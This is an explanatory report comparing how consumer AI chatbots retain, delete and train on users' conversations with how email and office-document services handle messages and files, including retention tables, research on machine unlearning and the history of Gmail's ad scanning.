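# How consumer AI chatbots keep and train on conversations, compared with email and office-document services

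## What a cloud service does with what people type

A cloud service is software that runs on a company's computers and that people use over the internet. Email has worked this way for decades, and office documents have more recently. Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook, Google Docs and the online versions of Word and Excel all keep people's messages and documents on company servers. Chatbots, which are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, are newer. The main ones for the general public are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. People now type into them much of what they once put in an email to a friend or a private document, such as symptoms, contracts and family quarrels, but the companies hold that text under different rules from those for email and documents.

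Gmail is still the largest of these services. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, a post from January 2026, reports that it has 3 billion users. SQ Magazine, citing Google, reports more than 3 billion users for Google Workspace, but Workspace bundles Gmail with Docs, Sheets and Drive, so the figure does not show how many people write documents there. The magazine also gives Workspace 50% of the office-software market and Microsoft's rival bundle, Microsoft 365, 45%, though these numbers are a rough guide at best.

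OpenAI reports weekly users, Google and Meta report monthly users, and Anthropic publishes no total. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (October 2026) compares these counts and uses outside estimates for Claude. Totals also vary considerably with the method. In May 2026 the research firm Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users, while Google announced 900 million. By August, Google had raised its figure to more than 1 billion, in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). For DeepSeek and Copilot, the table below uses web traffic measured by the analytics firm Similarweb. The DeepSeek number comes from 凤凰网's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026). According to the same article, visits are not people and leave out phone apps. The Copilot number comes from *You Trust Your Chatbot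 With Everything. Should You?*, a comparison of five chatbots' policies and settings by the law professor Christakis (2026).

| Service | Latest figure | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 3 billion users | January 2026 | Google |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly users | September 2026 | OpenAI's count, in The News in Data |
| Gemini | over 1 billion monthly users | August 2026 | Google |
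| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly users | May 2025 | Meta's count, in The News in Data |
| Claude | about 245 million monthly users | May 2026 | Sensor Tower's estimate, in The News in Data |
| Grok | 117 million monthly users | March 2026 | SpaceX's share-sale filing, in The News in Data |
| DeepSeek | about 328 million website visits in the month | October 2026 | Similarweb, in 凤凰网 |
| Copilot | 1.1% of visits to chatbot websites | January 2026 | Similarweb, in Christakis |

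### One message, two routes

Suppose a man emails his sister about headaches he has had for three weeks. His mail service saves a copy in his Sent folder and uses her address to find her mail service's server, which receives the message. Software there checks it for spam and malicious attachments and indexes its words so that she can search for it later. In Gmail, other software may also process the message. Google describes features that summarise a long exchange and draft a reply in the user's own style. Her reply travels back the same way. Both companies keep backups in case a disk fails. If the man later deletes his email, his provider removes it from view and, after some time, from its servers and backups, but his sister still has her copy.

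Now he types the same words into ChatGPT. The app sends them to OpenAI's servers, where software joins them to the earlier turns of the conversation and, if he has left the setting on, to facts saved from previous chats. A *safety classifier*, software that scores content for signs of abuse or rule-breaking, may check the text. The text then goes to the model, the part of the system that produces language. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds its reply by predicting one token after another, with some randomness in the choice. The service shows him the reply and stores it with his message in his history.

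Deleting the chat takes longer than it appears to. OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove a deleted chat from its systems, according to a help page current on 2 December 2026. The time between a user's deleting something and the provider's removing it is the *deletion lag*. This differs from the *retention period*, which is how long a provider keeps data before deleting it, whether or not the user ever asks. OpenAI also makes exceptions for chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons, and for *de-identified data*, which is content that a company has separated from the account and stripped of identifying details, as far as the method succeeds. Even without the man's name, a chat about his headaches, his job and his wife's family may still identify him to anyone who knows him.

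### Carrier and recipient

An email provider carries a message between two people, whereas a chatbot company is itself the recipient, and its product writes the reply. The comparison between the two kinds of service depends on this difference, and some of the law depends on it too.

An email service needs the address to deliver a message but doesn't need to read the contents, and some services are built so that they can't. An ordinary chatbot service cannot answer a question that its software cannot process, so it needs access to the content. The recipient of an email also has a copy, whereas the only other party to a chat is the company, so how long the text survives depends almost entirely on that company's rules. Companies also have different incentives to use the text. Google learns little about how well Gmail works from an email between brother and sister, but a chatbot company can see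 from a chat how its product performed, often with the user's complaint or thanks attached. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out.

Search engines also receive what people type, and have been collecting queries for far longer than chatbots. Christakis partly accepts the objection that chatbots therefore raise nothing new, since both services process what people type on remote servers and may keep it to improve the product. But people disclose more to chatbots. Someone who searches for "symptoms headache nausea" reveals a worry, while someone who tells a chatbot about three weeks of symptoms, the spouse who does not know and the specialist he cannot afford has written something closer to a letter, about himself and others.

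Document services mostly belong with the carriers, though a draft in Google Docs may have no recipient at all, and the company simply stores it for the writer. The distinction between carrier and recipient has also become less clear. A new Gmail feature lets subscribers ask questions about their inbox, such as who quoted for last year's bathroom renovation, and Google's Gemini model writes the answer. Google is then both the carrier of the plumber's email and the recipient of the subscriber's question about it. The distinction is also unclear for the chatbots Copilot and Meta AI, which are built into Windows, Microsoft 365, WhatsApp and Instagram. Christakis left both out of the study because a user's privacy there depends as much on the surrounding platform as on the chatbot.

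### Five uses of the same text

*Storing* means keeping a copy of a text on the company's machines. *Scanning* means using software to read content automatically for any purpose, including filtering spam, building a search index and choosing advertisements. *Human review* means that employees or contractors read what users wrote. *Personalisation* means using a person's content to shape the service for that person. *Training use* means using people's content to adjust a model that will serve other people.

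Personalisation and training are the easiest uses to confuse, because in both cases the chatbot seems to have learned something. Chatbot memory is a form of personalisation. The service saves a note, for example that the user gets headaches, and adds it to the model's input the next time he writes. He can delete the note, and the model itself has not changed. Training changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

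ChatGPT's settings show how far the five can be separated. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, a help page from mid-2026, confirms that a user can switch off training and still keep a full history. Memory has its own switch. OpenAI lists four reasons authorised people may read chats: abuse or security investigations, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out of training removes only the last.

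A *temporary chat*, which some providers call incognito or private, does not appear in the chat history and is not used for training. For safety reasons, OpenAI can store such a chat for as long as 30 days. Its temporary chats can draw on existing memories but don't add to them.

Other companies link these uses. Christakis found one provider that stores chats for far longer if the user agrees to training, and at least two where clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Users can easily send such *feedback data*, a rating or report with the conversation attached, without realising how much it includes. All of this evidence comes from the companies' published policies and settings screens. Christakis did not audit the companies' internal systems, and an outsider cannot easily do so.

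### What training does to a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn text into a prediction. OpenAI illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's prediction is close to random. The training program compares it with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely in that context. It repeats this with each piece of text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts its datasets at trillions of tokens and lists users among the sources. A chat of a thousand tokens would be one billionth of a trillion-token dataset, though its share would be larger in a later training stage that used less text.

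After training, the chat has no particular place in the model. It has changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, and other texts have changed the same weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy techniques, describes the result as "a complex mixture of the whole training dataset". OpenAI says its models keep no copies of what they train on. That is a fair description of how a model holds information, but it does not rule out a model repeating a passage word for word, and OpenAI says in another explainer that models may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. Text that appears thousands of times pushes the weights the same way thousands of times. A private chat normally appears once, so it is less likely to be repeated, though it still could be.

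The man with the headaches may later want his chat removed from the trained model. Researchers call this machine unlearning, and their usual standard is the model the company would have had if it had trained without his chat. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that the trained model and the text to be forgotten are sometimes not enough to produce that model. In the paper's simplest case, a program learns where fever begins from labelled temperatures and stores only the lowest reading labelled "fever". One clinic's fever readings are 38.0, 38.2 and 39.1, and another's are 38.0, 39.5 and 40.2, so both programs store 38.0. If the patient with that reading withdraws, the first program should change to 38.2 and the second to 39.5, but the correct new value can't be worked out from 38.0 alone.

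The missing information was in the training data, but training discarded it. With *n* examples from *N* possible values, such a program retains about log(*N*/*n*) bits of information about its data. To be able to fulfil any request to delete up to *m* examples (where *m* is at most half of *n*), it would have to retain on the order of *m* × log(*N*/*n*) bits, so the amount of information it must keep grows with the number of deletions it has to allow for.

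Those proofs concern simple learners, and a company that still has its training data is in a better position than the two clinics' programs. But companies train language models in stages, which adds another difficulty. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) put models through identical stages in different orders and then applied unlearning. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% with the order. An unlearning method that ignores the order of training therefore cannot reliably reproduce the result of retraining.

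Retraining a model without the chat works, but *SoK* points out that it can take months, which is far out of proportion to one person's request. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a design that divides the training data into portions, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part of the model. This doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. A company can instead train its model not to reveal a text. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", objects to using the word for this method, because a model that no longer discloses something has not been shown to match one that never trained on it.

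Opting out stops OpenAI from using a person's new conversations for training, but does not affect models that have already learned from old ones. This makes the *opt-out default*, under which a use goes ahead unless the user turns it off, unusually important. Someone who discovers the setting after a year can still delete their stored chats, but has no comparable way to remove them from a model that has already been trained on them.

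### Consumer and business accounts

The rules also depend on the kind of account. A *consumer account* is a free or paid account that an individual holds under a provider's standard terms. A *business account* is an account or developer connection under a commercial contract, and providers usually exclude it from training by default. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as individual ones, so even a Pro subscriber has a consumer account. OpenAI classes ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and its healthcare version as business products, along with the API, which developers use to build ChatGPT's models into their own products. It does not train on content from any of these unless the customer chooses to share it.

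That choice belongs to the organisation that signs the contract, not necessarily to the person typing. Sonoma State University's *Will my information be used to train ChatGPT’s models?* tells its users that a system-wide agreement with OpenAI rules out training on their chats. A student who uses ChatGPT through the university has that protection without changing any settings. If she uses a personal account, whether her chats can be used for training depends on whether she has turned that setting off.

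Email and office software also come in separate consumer and business versions. Google sells Workspace to organisations and manages their Gmail separately from the free version. Workspace has more than 11 million paying customers, according to SQ Magazine. Google announced Gemini features for Gmail in January 2026, but they began to reach business customers only in February, starting with those in an early-testing programme (Barnes, 2026, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*).

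## How long chats, email and documents are kept, and what deletion does

### The rule for email and documents

Email and document services generally keep what people put in them until those people delete it. Microsoft, for example, has no policy of deleting Outlook.com mail by age. According to Slipstick, a website about Outlook, Microsoft removes old messages only from the Deleted Items and Junk folders, and from mailboxes that nobody has signed in to for a year.

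When a user deletes a Gmail message, it stays in the trash for 30 days, and then Gmail deletes it permanently, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. During that time, the user can recover the message or permanently delete it sooner by choosing "Delete forever" in the trash. Google Drive, which stores Google Docs, also keeps deleted files in the trash for 30 days. Until 13 October 2020, Drive kept them there until the user emptied the trash, which could be years. Google (2020) told its business customers that the 30-day limit would make Drive consistent with Gmail and help ensure that discarded files were actually deleted.

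An item stays on Google's computers for a while after it leaves the trash. According to a Google page that covers all its services, as of July 2026, the company first takes the item out of view and stops using it for personalisation. It then removes the item from its storage systems, which generally takes about two months from the time of deletion and often includes up to a month in which Google can undo a mistake. Software may check a storage system several times to confirm that nothing is left. Encrypted backups, kept in case of a disaster, can hold the item for up to six months. It isn't clear whether the month for undoing mistakes is the same as the 30 days in Gmail's trash.

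Outlook.com empties the Deleted Items folder after 30 days, but users can recover messages from a second folder, Recoverable Items, for another 30 days, according to a Microsoft help page online in August 2026. For some users, Outlook empties Deleted Items every time they sign out, which starts the second period sooner. The page gives no figure for how long backups are kept. OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, also empties a personal account's recycle bin after 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive*.

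For email, these periods apply only to the user's own copy. If the owner of a shared Google document puts it in the trash, other people can still open it until Google permanently deletes it. If someone other than the owner puts it in the trash, everyone else keeps access even after that person empties the trash.

Google may delete a personal account, including its email and documents, once nobody has used it for two years. Deletions under this policy could begin on 1 December 2023. Reading an email or running a search while signed in counts as use. Google emails the owner a warning first, and it exempts some accounts, including those with a current subscription or money left on a gift card. Google says the policy is for security. *Updating our inactive account policies* reports that abandoned accounts are at least ten times less likely than active ones to have two-step verification, a second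 proof of identity at sign-in, so they are easier to break into.

Microsoft acts sooner, closing an Outlook.com mailbox and deleting the mail if the owner hasn't signed in for one year, according to Microsoft's *Email is missing from your Outlook.com inbox*, though the Microsoft account itself lasts for two years. Microsoft also freezes OneDrive after a year of inactivity and deletes the files shortly afterwards. Someone who closes a Microsoft account on purpose has 60 days to reopen it.

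### Google's 18 months

Google has treated searches differently from email. Its server logs, automatic records of requests to its computers, stored each query with an IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Google used to keep these logs indefinitely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google shortens time it keeps consumer data* (2008).

In March 2007 Google announced that it would anonymise its search logs after 18 to 24 months. An advisory panel of European data-protection authorities asked it to explain why such a long period was proportionate. Google's privacy counsel replied in *How long should Google remember searches?* (Fleischer, 2007) that the company would anonymise the logs after 18 months. He wrote that Google needed them to improve its search results, fight fraud and spam, and meet its legal obligations, and he "firmly" rejected any shorter period. Scientific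 American's *Google slashes time it keeps user search links* reports that fifteen months later Google cut the period to nine months, which it called a difficult decision.

Separately from the logs it makes anonymous, Google saves signed-in users' searches in their accounts, where users can see them. It used to keep these searches until the user deleted them. In May 2019, *Introducing auto-delete controls for your Location History and activity data* (Monsees and McGriff, 2019) announced that users could have Google delete this activity automatically after 3 or 18 months. In June 2020, Google's *Keeping your private information private* announced that 18 months would be the default for new accounts. This probably mattered more, because few people change a default. Google left existing users' settings alone but promised to remind them of the option. For YouTube it chose a default of 36 months.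 The 2020 announcement doesn't mention the logs of 2007, so the number 18 may be a coincidence.

Google exempted Gmail, Drive and Photos from these defaults because it had designed them to store people's personal content. When it later set a default for Gemini, it chose 18 months, the same as for searches. By default, a Gemini chat about a family quarrel is therefore deleted after 18 months, while an email about the quarrel stays in the user's account. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, which is closer to how Google handles email.

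### The chatbots' periods

The table gives the retention periods for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, and its *US privacy policy* of 18 May 2026. An OpenAI help page current in December 2026 repeats the 30-day rules. The Gemini entries come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of 27 March 2026, the questions and answers Google updated on 5 May, and Google's general page on deletion. The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood in July 2026.

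| Kind of data | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | no expiry stated; the user can delete them at any time |
| Deleted chats | up to 30 days | about 2 months on live systems, up to 6 months in backups | up to 30 days |
| Temporary chats | up to 30 days | 72 hours | no separate period stated |
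| Feedback data | no period stated | up to 3 years | 5 years |
| Chats that a person has reviewed | no separate period stated | up to 3 years | no separate period stated |
| Chats flagged for breaking the rules | no fixed limit | up to 3 years after human review; otherwise no fixed limit | up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
| De-identified training data | no period stated | no period stated | up to 5 years |
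| Date of the documents | May to December 2026 | March to July 2026 | July 2026 |

All three companies make exceptions for legal obligations, so a court can extend the normal limit of "up to 30 days". A court order temporarily suspended OpenAI's deletions.

Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, and users can restore them during that time. ChatGPT also has a 30-day deletion period, but its users can't restore a deleted chat, even with help from OpenAI's support staff and even if the company still has it. Archiving a chat only moves it out of view, and OpenAI keeps it as long as any other chat.

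According to Anthropic's own page, the 30-day retention period for Claude chats begins when the user deletes a chat. A separate five-year period applies to de-identified copies in the systems that prepare training data. Anthropic introduced it in 2025, when the company switched to training on consumer chats by default. It covers only chats that the user starts or resumes with the training setting on, so someone who reopens an old conversation to ask one more question may bring it under the longer period. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which compares the privacy policies of six American developers, gives Anthropic's retention period as 30 days for people who have opted out of training and five years for everyone else. That suggests, contrary to Anthropic's page, that an opted-out user's history is deleted after a month even if the user hasn't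 deleted it.

Anthropic now keeps feedback data for five years, down from ten in July 2024. The periods for flagged chats and their scores are the same as in July 2024. A separate 30-day rule for its strongest models, in force since 9 June 2026, doesn't affect consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

How long Google keeps Gemini chats depends mainly on a setting called Keep Activity. It is on by default for adults, and Google saves their chats for 18 months. If the user turns it off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies, and Google holds the rest partly in case a system fails. If a user with the setting off sends feedback about an answer, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them. Google may keep what its reviewers read for up to three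 years instead of 72 hours, disconnected from the user's account.

The evidence for Copilot and Meta AI is older and less exact. King and colleagues examined the policies as they stood in May 2025 and classed Meta, but not Microsoft, as keeping chats indefinitely. Meta's policy allowed it to keep information for as long as necessary to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests, so a user couldn't work out a deletion date. The comparison gives no deletion lag for either chatbot. Grok and DeepSeek are also missing from the table because there was no reliable dated figure for either.

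### A health question with dates

Suppose the man with the headaches types his question on 1 January 2026 and deletes it on 10 January. The next table shows the last day a copy of his words may exist. It applies the rules above, although the companies published some of the current versions later in the year. Where a company doesn't explain when a period begins, the count starts in early January. Legal exceptions could make any of these dates later.

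| Where he typed it | What happened to it | Last day a copy may exist |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ordinary chat, deleted on 10 January | 9 February 2026 |
| ChatGPT | temporary chat | 31 January 2026 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI had de-identified it before he deleted it | no stated limit |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI banned the content or his account | no stated limit |
| Gemini | ordinary chat, deleted on 10 January | about 10 March 2026 on live systems; about 10 July in backups |
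| Gemini | temporary chat, or Keep Activity off | 4 January 2026 |
| Gemini | a reviewer read it, with or without feedback from him | early January 2029 |
| Claude | ordinary chat with training off, deleted on 10 January | 9 February 2026 |
| Claude | ordinary chat with training on, deleted on 10 January | 9 February 2026; possibly early January 2031 for a de-identified copy |
| Claude | he sent feedback on it | early January 2031 |
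| Claude | safety software flagged it | early January 2028; its score, early January 2033 |
| Gmail | he moved the email to the trash | about 9 April 2026 on live systems; about 9 August in backups |
| Gmail | he also chose "Delete forever" the same day | about 10 March 2026 on live systems; about 10 July in backups |
| Outlook.com | he moved the email to Deleted Items | recoverable until 11 March 2026; no stated limit for backups |
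| His sister's mailbox | she did nothing | no limit |

The Google dates are approximate. Google says data typically takes two months to leave its live systems, but doesn't say whether the six months for backups start when the user deletes something or when it leaves those systems. If they start when it leaves the live systems, each backup date would be about two months later. Backups may also hold a 72-hour chat for longer than 72 hours, since Google's general page on backups lists no exception for Gemini.

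The uncertain entry for Claude concerns a chat that Anthropic had already copied for training. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a chat the user has deleted, but doesn't say directly that it erases the de-identified copy. Christakis takes deletion to override the five-year period. This is the more natural reading, because Anthropic would have little use for a training copy it had promised not to train on. If this reading is right, the man's words are gone by 9 February in this case too.

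A temporary ChatGPT chat may be stored for as long as an ordinary chat that the user deletes the same day. If the Chat took place on 1 January, either kind could be kept until 31 January. The temporary mode's only storage advantage is that the user doesn't have to remember to delete the chat. Gemini's temporary mode makes a much bigger difference to storage, because it keeps chats for 72 hours instead of months.

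If he never deletes anything, the order changes. Gemini begins removing the chat on 1 July 2027, but it would stay on live systems until about 1 September that year and in backups until about 1 January 2028. The email has no scheduled deletion date, and neither does the chat in ChatGPT or Claude. If he also stops using his accounts after 10 January 2026, Microsoft may delete his mail a year later and Google may do so from January 2028.

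### Whether chatbots keep text longer than email

ChatGPT keeps an ordinary saved chat in much the same way as Gmail keeps a saved message, and Gemini by default keeps one for less time. OpenAI and Anthropic also state a shorter time for deletion, 30 days, than Google, which states two months plus further time for backups. This comparison relies on the companies' own descriptions, and they may not all count the time in the same way. Google gives a separate figure for backups, while OpenAI gives one for files that business customers store in ChatGPT, which may stay in backups for up to 30 more days, but not for consumer chats.

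King and colleagues are more worried about how long chatbots keep data. They report that all six developers appear to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or to assess quality, and they class OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as keeping chats themselves indefinitely. Their test was whether a company deletes chats periodically. Gmail would fail it too, since it keeps messages until the user removes them. Most people would be alarmed if it didn't, because they want to be able to find an old contract or a message from a parent who has died. It's less clear that they want a chatbot to keep their question about a rash for ten years. The better objection to keeping chats until the user deletes them is that a period that suits a mailbox can be excessive for a list of questions.

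Chatbots do keep text longer under exceptions to their usual deletion rules. If a reviewer reads a Gemini chat on the day the user writes it, Google can keep a copy until 2029, even if the user deletes the original that evening. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. Email providers also make exceptions, some with no fixed time limit. Google may keep data from any of its services for longer to prevent fraud or comply with the law, and it keeps "reasonable records" of feedback that people send from Gmail or Drive. But a complaint about Gmail need not include any emails, whereas if a user gives a ChatGPT response a thumbs-down, OpenAI can use the whole conversation for training.

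Users can't easily tell whether an exception applies to them. Google says that people review "a subset" of chats but doesn't give its size. Christakis recommends that companies tell users, where feasible, when someone escalates a conversation for review, or give them a log of who has had access. Without such a notice or log, the man with the headaches can work out all the dates in the table but can't tell which row applies to him.

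Once an email is sent, the recipient's copy probably matters more than any difference between the providers' rules, because the recipient may keep it for decades or forward it. An unshared document or unsent draft is more like a chat, and Google's rules would allow a backup copy of it to survive longer after deletion than OpenAI's 30 days.

### What deletion doesn't reach

Some copies remain because the user has, in effect, stored the text twice. A file uploaded to ChatGPT may be in a separate store called Library or Space, and it stays there when the user deletes the chat. If the man uploads a letter from his neurologist and later deletes the conversation, he has to check that store for the letter too. Files added to a project last until he deletes the file or the project. Files uploaded to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up by a user for a particular task, last until he deletes the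 GPT. In each case, OpenAI then allows itself another 30 days to delete the files.

Deletion in Gemini has similar gaps. Google warns that deleting a chat doesn't remove a public link the user has made to it, so anyone with the link can still read the text. Deleting Gemini activity also doesn't delete data in other Google services. Other companies' apps that the user has connected to Gemini handle the data they receive under their own policies. Gemini can also run small apps made by other users, who can see whatever a person types into the apps and save it elsewhere.

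The user can find and delete most of those copies, but not the next group. Google disconnects a Gemini chat from the user's account before a reviewer at one of its contractors reads it. This gives the user some protection from the reviewer, but it also means that the delete button doesn't remove the chat, because the button works only on chats connected to the account. Google gives this as its reason for keeping reviewed chats after users clear their activity. OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats works in the same way.

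Deleting a chat also can't remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it. Anthropic leaves a deleted chat in any Claude training run that is already in progress, so the man's chat may be included even though he deleted it nine days after typing it. That depends on Anthropic's training schedule, which he has no way of knowing.

Companies also keep records about the use of their services. Google keeps a record of how often a person uses Gemini until that person deletes their whole account. OpenAI keeps a record of each request to erase personal data so it can prove it complied. Anthropic's seven-year safety scores are more troubling because they can outlast the flagged chat by five years. Once the chat is deleted, nobody can reread it to check whether the score was fair.

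### Separating storage from training

Christakis's first recommendation is that users should be able to keep a full chat history with training turned off, and that the retention period should not depend on the training choice. Someone might want to keep chats for years, to reread them or continue where they stopped, without ever agreeing to let the company use them to build its next model.

When Gemini's Keep Activity setting is on, Google currently saves chats and uses them to improve its models. Users who don't want their chats used for training have to turn the setting off, which means giving up a saved history and disconnecting Gemini from Gmail, Google Docs, Maps and other services. ChatGPT already lets people keep their history while opting out of training, so there is no technical reason to tie the two together.

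Claude differs in that users can have a chat history whether or not they allow training, but if they allow it, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. Christakis objects that a person who agrees to help improve the model also accepts much longer storage. The setting appears to be about how chats are used, and many people will answer it with only that in mind. Longer storage carries its own risk, because stored text can leak and courts and police can demand it. King and colleagues warn that the demand for training data may lead companies away from data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only what it needs for a specific purpose.

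Taken literally, though, the recommendation can't quite work, because a company that deletes a chat this month can't train on it next year. If a user has freely agreed to training, that agreement covers some extra storage, and a de-identified copy is at least less dangerous than one with a name on it. But the agreement doesn't determine how long the storage should last, and Anthropic's page gives no reason for choosing five years over one or two.

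Google's search logs are a reason to be sceptical when companies do explain how long they keep data. In 2007 Google gave several reasons for needing 18 months and rejected anything less. By the end of 2008 it had cut the period to nine months. Google still considered this a sacrifice, and outsiders can't measure what it lost, but search kept working. A company's first estimate of how long it needs people's data is probably closer to the period it would prefer than to the shortest it could manage with.

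A more practical version of Christakis's proposal would let people keep their history with training off, set a separate, published time limit for training copies, and make the delete button erase both the history and the training copies. OpenAI meets the first condition but not the other two. In its privacy policy, the exception for de-identified chats applies to users who allow training, so their deleted conversations may be kept with no stated time limit. Someone who wants a health question to disappear from ChatGPT is therefore better off turning training off before typing it than relying on deleting it afterwards. Some trace may still remain, because OpenAI also de-identifies personal data for research and to study how people use its services, and doesn't make this depend on the training setting.

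## Reading content to choose advertisements

A company that keeps people's text can also earn money by using it to choose advertisements. Google began using email this way in 2004 and announced in 2017 that it would stop. OpenAI began using chats this way in February 2026.

### How Gmail matched ads to messages

When Google announced Gmail, it offered each user a gigabyte of free storage, much more than Yahoo or Microsoft's Hotmail did. It planned to pay for this with short text ads next to the messages. Advertisers chose keywords and paid Google when someone clicked on their ads. *Stop the Abuse of Gmail!*, a 2005 law-review article by Yang, describes the matching software, AdSense, as fully automatic. It scanned incoming messages for keywords and selected matching ads.

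The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, questioned Google about the details within about two weeks of the announcement. When a user clicked to open a message, software extracted what Google called "concepts" from the text, and the message then appeared with ads already beside it. Google said it kept no record of the concepts or of which ads it had shown to whom. Advertisers didn't receive the message, but if the user clicked on an ad, the advertiser saw the user's IP address, as with most online advertising. According to Yang, Google vice president Wayne Rosing also said the company wouldn't sell ads tied to certain sensitive words.

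If the man with the headaches had emailed his sister at her Gmail address in 2004, Gmail might have shown her an ad for painkillers, unless Google treated "headache" as a sensitive word. He wouldn't have seen the ad or agreed to have his message scanned, and he might not have had a Gmail account.

EFF was more concerned about a cookie, a small file in the user's browser, that both Gmail and Google's search engine could read. The cookie could be used to link an email address, and often a real name, to a history of searches. Google said it wasn't linking them, but EFF expected it to do so if a court ordered it to. EFF advised Gmail users to delete the cookie often.

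### The objections of 2004

On 6 April 2004, the World Privacy Forum and 30 other organisations and campaigners asked Google's founders to suspend Gmail. They wanted Google to stop scanning the full text of emails to choose ads, and to set firm limits on how long it kept data and which parts of the company could combine it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Organizations Urge Google to Suspend Gmail* (2004) reprints their letter.

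Google's main defence was that only a computer read the mail. According to the letter, a computer's reading could be just as invasive as a person's because it can store, remember and connect far more. Pam Dixon, who led the World Privacy Forum, said in ClickZ's *Google Responds to Gmail Privacy Concerns*, "The fact that it's machines is irrelevant." This objection seems right about profiles, which software can build for millions of people at once. It's less convincing about embarrassment, because most people would mind a stranger reading their letter about a divorce more than a keyword filter processing it.

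Spam filters also read email, and few people object to them. According to the letter, the difference is that filters remove harmful material, whereas Google's software would insert new material from third parties, and would do so again every time the user reopened an old message. But that difference concerns what happens after the email is read. A stronger reason for treating the two differently is that a spam filter benefits the recipient, while ad software mainly benefits the advertiser and Google.

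The groups and Google also disagreed about what records the system kept. According to the letter, it kept audit trails of the ads, while Google had told EFF that it kept no log of the ads served to each user. Outsiders couldn't check either claim. A business that charges by the click needs some records, so the groups were probably right that records existed, but those records didn't have to identify anyone.

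The letter expressed more concern about the future than about the ads. It argued that once a system for analysing everyone's mail existed, Google or another company could find new uses for it, and a government could demand access. It cited a case in which the FBI had obtained an order making a car-navigation company turn its system into a listening device. Yang adds that the company complied for 30 days but later won on appeal.

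Yang thought the critics were unfair to Google. Yahoo showed banner ads from outside firms that put their own tracking cookies on users' computers, while Gmail's text ads placed no such cookies. Yang compared Gmail to a supermarket that gives shoppers coupons based on their past purchases, where people accept some monitoring and get something in return. The comparison fits Gmail's users, who had agreed to Google's terms, but not the people who wrote to them, who had neither agreed to those terms nor received free storage.

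California state senator Liz Figueroa proposed a bill that, in an early version, banned scanning email unless both the sender and the recipient consented. This would probably have ended Gmail's ads, since Google had no practical way to ask every sender. Google opposed the bill. CRN's *Calif. Senate OKs E-Mail Scanning Limits* reports that Google became neutral after amendments, and that the version that reached a vote allowed scanning for marketing.

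The state Senate passed the bill by 25 votes to 8 on 27 May, according to Open States' *SB 1822* (2004). The bill became stricter again in the Assembly. The July text, which Yang quotes, would have forbidden email providers to infer personal details or message content for their own marketing, while still allowing spam and virus filters. It would also have required them to delete a message when the customer asked. The Assembly took no further action, and the bill lapsed in November.

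### From single messages to profiles

In 2004 Google described a system that scanned one message, chose an ad and kept neither. The system had changed by 2010, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Google Reading Your [Redacted]* (2014), an article by lawyers who represented news organisations in a lawsuit over the scanning. Google analysed mail with software called Content OneBox, which worked on stored messages and so missed people who read their Gmail on an iPhone or in Outlook, people who deleted messages unopened, and organisations that had turned ads off. Google moved the software to the delivery stage, where it could process a message before the recipient opened it.

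This account relies on what the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court, so it gives one side's view of Google's motives. But Lucy Koh, the judge in a later case, also described Google doing more than matching an ad to an open message. In an order that Fortune (2017) quotes, she wrote that Google analysed messages from people outside Gmail "for the purpose of creating user profiles of the Gmail users", and a profile lasts after the message is closed. The groups had warned in 2004 that scanning would spread to new uses, and within about six years Google itself had put it to new uses.

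Switching ads off also made the scanning harder to notice. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy researcher at Berkeley who had signed the 2004 letter for another group, observed that users recognise profiling only when they see ads. A student whose university had switched them off had no reason to suspect that software was still analysing her mail for Google's benefit.

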